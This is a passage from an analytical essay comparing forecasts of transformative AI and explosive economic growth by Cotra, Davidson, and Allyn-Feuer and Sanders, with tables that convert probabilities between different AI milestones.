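Combining Cotra's probability of AI's arrival with Davidson's cautious figure for growth, one third, gives 27%. This is close to his central estimate, but using his central figure for growth instead gives 48%. His own prior gives only 7% with the cautious figure, so his minimum of 10% depends on his having also used her forecast and the survey.

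Davidson's calculation can be laid out as a series of steps from her figure to his.

| Step | Probability after the step |
|---|---|
| Cotra's estimate for 2100 | 80% |
| Require the AI by 2080, so that growth has time to rise | 70% |
| Apply Davidson's adjustments to Cotra's framework | 50% |
| Average with the survey and his own prior | 44% |
| Allow for growth theory failing to predict the effect | 35% |
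| Allow for an unforeseen bottleneck | 26% |

He then added the small chance of explosive growth without advanced AI and rounded up to 30%.

The time needed for growth to rise accounts for ten points of the 54-percentage-point difference between the first and last rows. Davidson thought the actual delay would probably be years rather than decades, so ten points may be too many.

Cotra's condition that people deploy the AI everywhere explains some of the rest. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, she pointed out that developers might instead use such systems for purposes such as military advantage. The world might then never see the full growth they could produce.

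The proviso covers only what people choose to do with the AI. If slow experiments or scarce materials would keep growth below 20% however widely people used it, the AI would not meet Cotra's definition. Choices about use belong in the last step of Davidson's calculation, which accounts for nine points. That step also covers physical bottlenecks and, as Davidson explained to a reader, the possibility that AI unexpectedly prevents growth by reshaping society. The proviso therefore explains fewer than nine points.

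The different growth thresholds explain little of the difference between the forecasts. Davidson gave about an 8% chance that growth in income per person would exceed 5% a year for more than 20 years without becoming explosive. Even if growth reached 20–30% in all of those cases, counting them would add only about eight percentage points to his estimate for explosive growth. His categories do exclude short bursts, because he required explosive growth to last more than ten years.

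Timing, use and the threshold together explain at most about half of the gap. Much of the rest is disagreement about when capable AI will arrive. Part of that disagreement is also about the milestone, because Davidson's adjustments to Cotra's framework partly reflect his view of what explosive growth requires. He was not confident that a system with human-level analytic and scientific skills but no body would be enough.

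Davidson and Cotra may also have made different assumptions about disasters. In the same exchange with a reader, Davidson wrote that his probabilities assume civilisation does not collapse from any cause. Someone who gives collapse this century a 10% chance would have to lower Davidson's 30% to 27%.

Turning Cotra's 80% into a probability that the economy will grow by 20–30% a year therefore requires a separate estimate of how likely people are to use the AI widely.

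### Capability and impact in Davidson's 2023 report

Davidson measured capability and impact separately in his 2023 report. For capability, he used the share of cognitive tasks that AI could "readily" automate, whether or not it had replaced anyone yet. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to adapt their work to the AI, that they could do so within a year if they made it a priority, and that there is enough computing power to run enough copies to replace everyone doing those tasks.

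The full *Takeoff speeds report* measures impact by the time it takes annual world economic growth to rise from 5% to 20%. Davidson thought the speed of AI's impact was probably the more important question, but harder to forecast because more factors affect it. He generally expected impact to develop more slowly than capability, since regulation and caution could keep advanced AI out of the economy for years. But if the rules held until AI was far beyond human level, and the AI then overcame them, impact could develop faster than capability, with most of it coming suddenly. He also warned that economic signs might appear long after AI had developed dangerous capabilities.

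To convert a forecast of transformative AI into one of AGI, Davidson assumed that AGI takes ten times as much computation to train. He also lowered the probability that training takes more computation than all of animal evolution, from 10% to 4%. In the worked example of Cotra's model, a tenfold increase in the computation required delays the forecast date by about two and a half to four years.

Despite this higher bar, his model's median year for automating all cognitive tasks was 2043, ten years before the median in Cotra's spreadsheet. In his model, AI systems short of AGI already speed up research, and spending on the largest training runs rises further. Because his milestone is harder to reach, the ten-year gap understates how much these new assumptions changed the forecast.

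The model also produces a surprising order of events. The table shows the median time for world output to double as full automation approaches.

| Years before AI could automate all cognitive tasks | Doubling time of world output |
|---|---|
| 10 | 21.1 years |
| 5 | 8.4 years |
| 2 | 2.4 years |
| 1 | 0.7 years |

An economy that doubles every 2.4 years grows by about 33% a year. In the model, explosive growth therefore begins about two years before AI can do all cognitive work, whereas the usual assumption is that AGI comes first. But the model has no delay between developing an AI system and deploying it, and Davidson cautioned that its growth rates are therefore too high. A delay of even a few years would put AGI first.

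### A forecast of "transformative AGI" below 1%

A much more demanding milestone can produce a very low probability. In a 2023 entry to an Open Philanthropy essay contest, Ari Allyn-Feuer of the drug company GSK and Ted Sanders of OpenAI estimated a 0.4% chance that "transformative AGI" would arrive by 2043. They defined this as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, which they took to require AI that does most human work for under $25 an hour.

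They listed ten events that all had to happen and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened. The table combines the last five.

| Event by 2043 | Chance, given the earlier events | Chance of everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| Developers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than people | 40% | 24% |
| Running one costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
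| Companies build cheap, high-quality robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation, delays caused by AI, war, pandemics and depressions do not derail progress | 38% | 0.4% |

The last column shows how much the probability depends on the milestone. The chance of suitable algorithms and fast learning, at any price, is 24%. Adding the limit on running costs lowers it to about 4%. This point in the list is the closest to Davidson's AGI, for which his prior implies roughly 10% by 2043. The remaining events, which concern robots, large-scale production and the state of the world, reduce the chance by another factor of ten. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders stressed that their bar was far higher than "mere" AGI.

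The main reply, in a long comment, was that the method requires too many separate successes, because one success can make up for the lack of another. For example, very efficient algorithms would make AI cheap to run even if chips improved slowly, and AI that was good at research could help design the robots. The commenter compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above its average. The correct answer is 50%, but requiring each of the five to be above its own average gives 1/32, or about 3%.

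Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had tried to avoid this mistake. They defined the events broadly enough to allow for different technologies, and assumed that a world on course for AGI would build chip factories far faster than today's world does. The commenter withdrew part of the criticism after finding that the pair had considered algorithms much more efficient than the brain. But the commenter still thought the overall method was unreasonable and doubted it would have worked well on historical examples.

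The essay and Cotra's report also differ on how much computation the brain does. The commenter read the essay as assuming about 1 million to 10 million operations each time a synapse fires, whereas Cotra's central estimate assumes one to ten. This helps explain the 16% for running costs, the lowest figure in the list. If that figure were 80%, the final answer would be 2% instead of 0.4%. The forecast is therefore low partly because of the milestone and partly because of a pessimistic technical estimate, and converting it to another milestone would correct only for the difference in milestones.

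### Automated research without explosive growth

The commenter expected AI to automate research, which would then help automate physical work. In his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson similarly assumed that AI could automate cognitive tasks in software and hardware research somewhat more easily than those elsewhere in the economy. By the time AI could automate 20% of tasks in the whole economy, it might already have automated 40% of the tasks in that research.

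He also expected shorter delays in putting AI to work in AI research and chip production. Customers don't deal directly with these activities, so he thought they would face fewer regulations and less backlash from people who distrust AI. Automating 40% of the tasks in two fields would still be a long way from PASTA.

A formula from the same report suggests why this level of automation need not bring explosive growth. If AI automates a share x of the tasks in some activity, output rises by a factor of at least 1 / (1 − x). Under the report's preferred estimate of how much the remaining human tasks limit output, it rises by at most the cube of that factor. Automating 40% of research tasks would therefore multiply research output by about 1.7 to 4.6, and automating 20% of tasks in the whole economy would multiply world output by about 1.25 to 2. Even a doubling of world output over ten years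 would add only about seven percentage points to annual growth.

A forecast of automated research could therefore come true while a forecast of explosive growth is still unresolved.

### The conversions

The table sets out each conversion, including several that people made without stating the assumption behind them.

| Conversion | Assumption | Direction | Who stated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI to PASTA | Machines that can do every task can do all scientific work | The HLMI probability is a minimum for PASTA | Karnofsky |
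| AGI to PASTA | Physical laboratory work is no obstacle | The AGI probability is a minimum for PASTA if the assumption holds | Karnofsky, without the assumption |
| Transformative AI to PASTA | AI can't make growth ten times faster without automating science | A minimum if the assumption holds; otherwise unclear | Karnofsky, without the assumption |
| PASTA to transformative AI | Automated science would transform the world | The PASTA probability is too high if the effect might not follow | Karnofsky |
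| HLMI to AGI | AGI requires only some of what HLMI requires | The HLMI probability is a minimum for AGI | Davidson |
| Transformative AI to AGI | AGI takes ten times as much computation to train | The date moves about two and a half to four years later in Cotra's model | Davidson, in his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy |
| Transformative AI to actual growth of 20–30% | People use the AI wherever it is profitable | The probability falls and the date moves later | Cotra, in her definition |
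| Human-level AI to growth above 30% | The AI arrives by 2080, growth theory applies and no bottleneck intervenes | Multiply by one third (cautious) or 60% (central) | Davidson |
| Growth above 30% to advanced AI | Almost nothing else could cause such growth | The probability falls by about 4% of its value | Davidson, through his 2% for growth without such AI |
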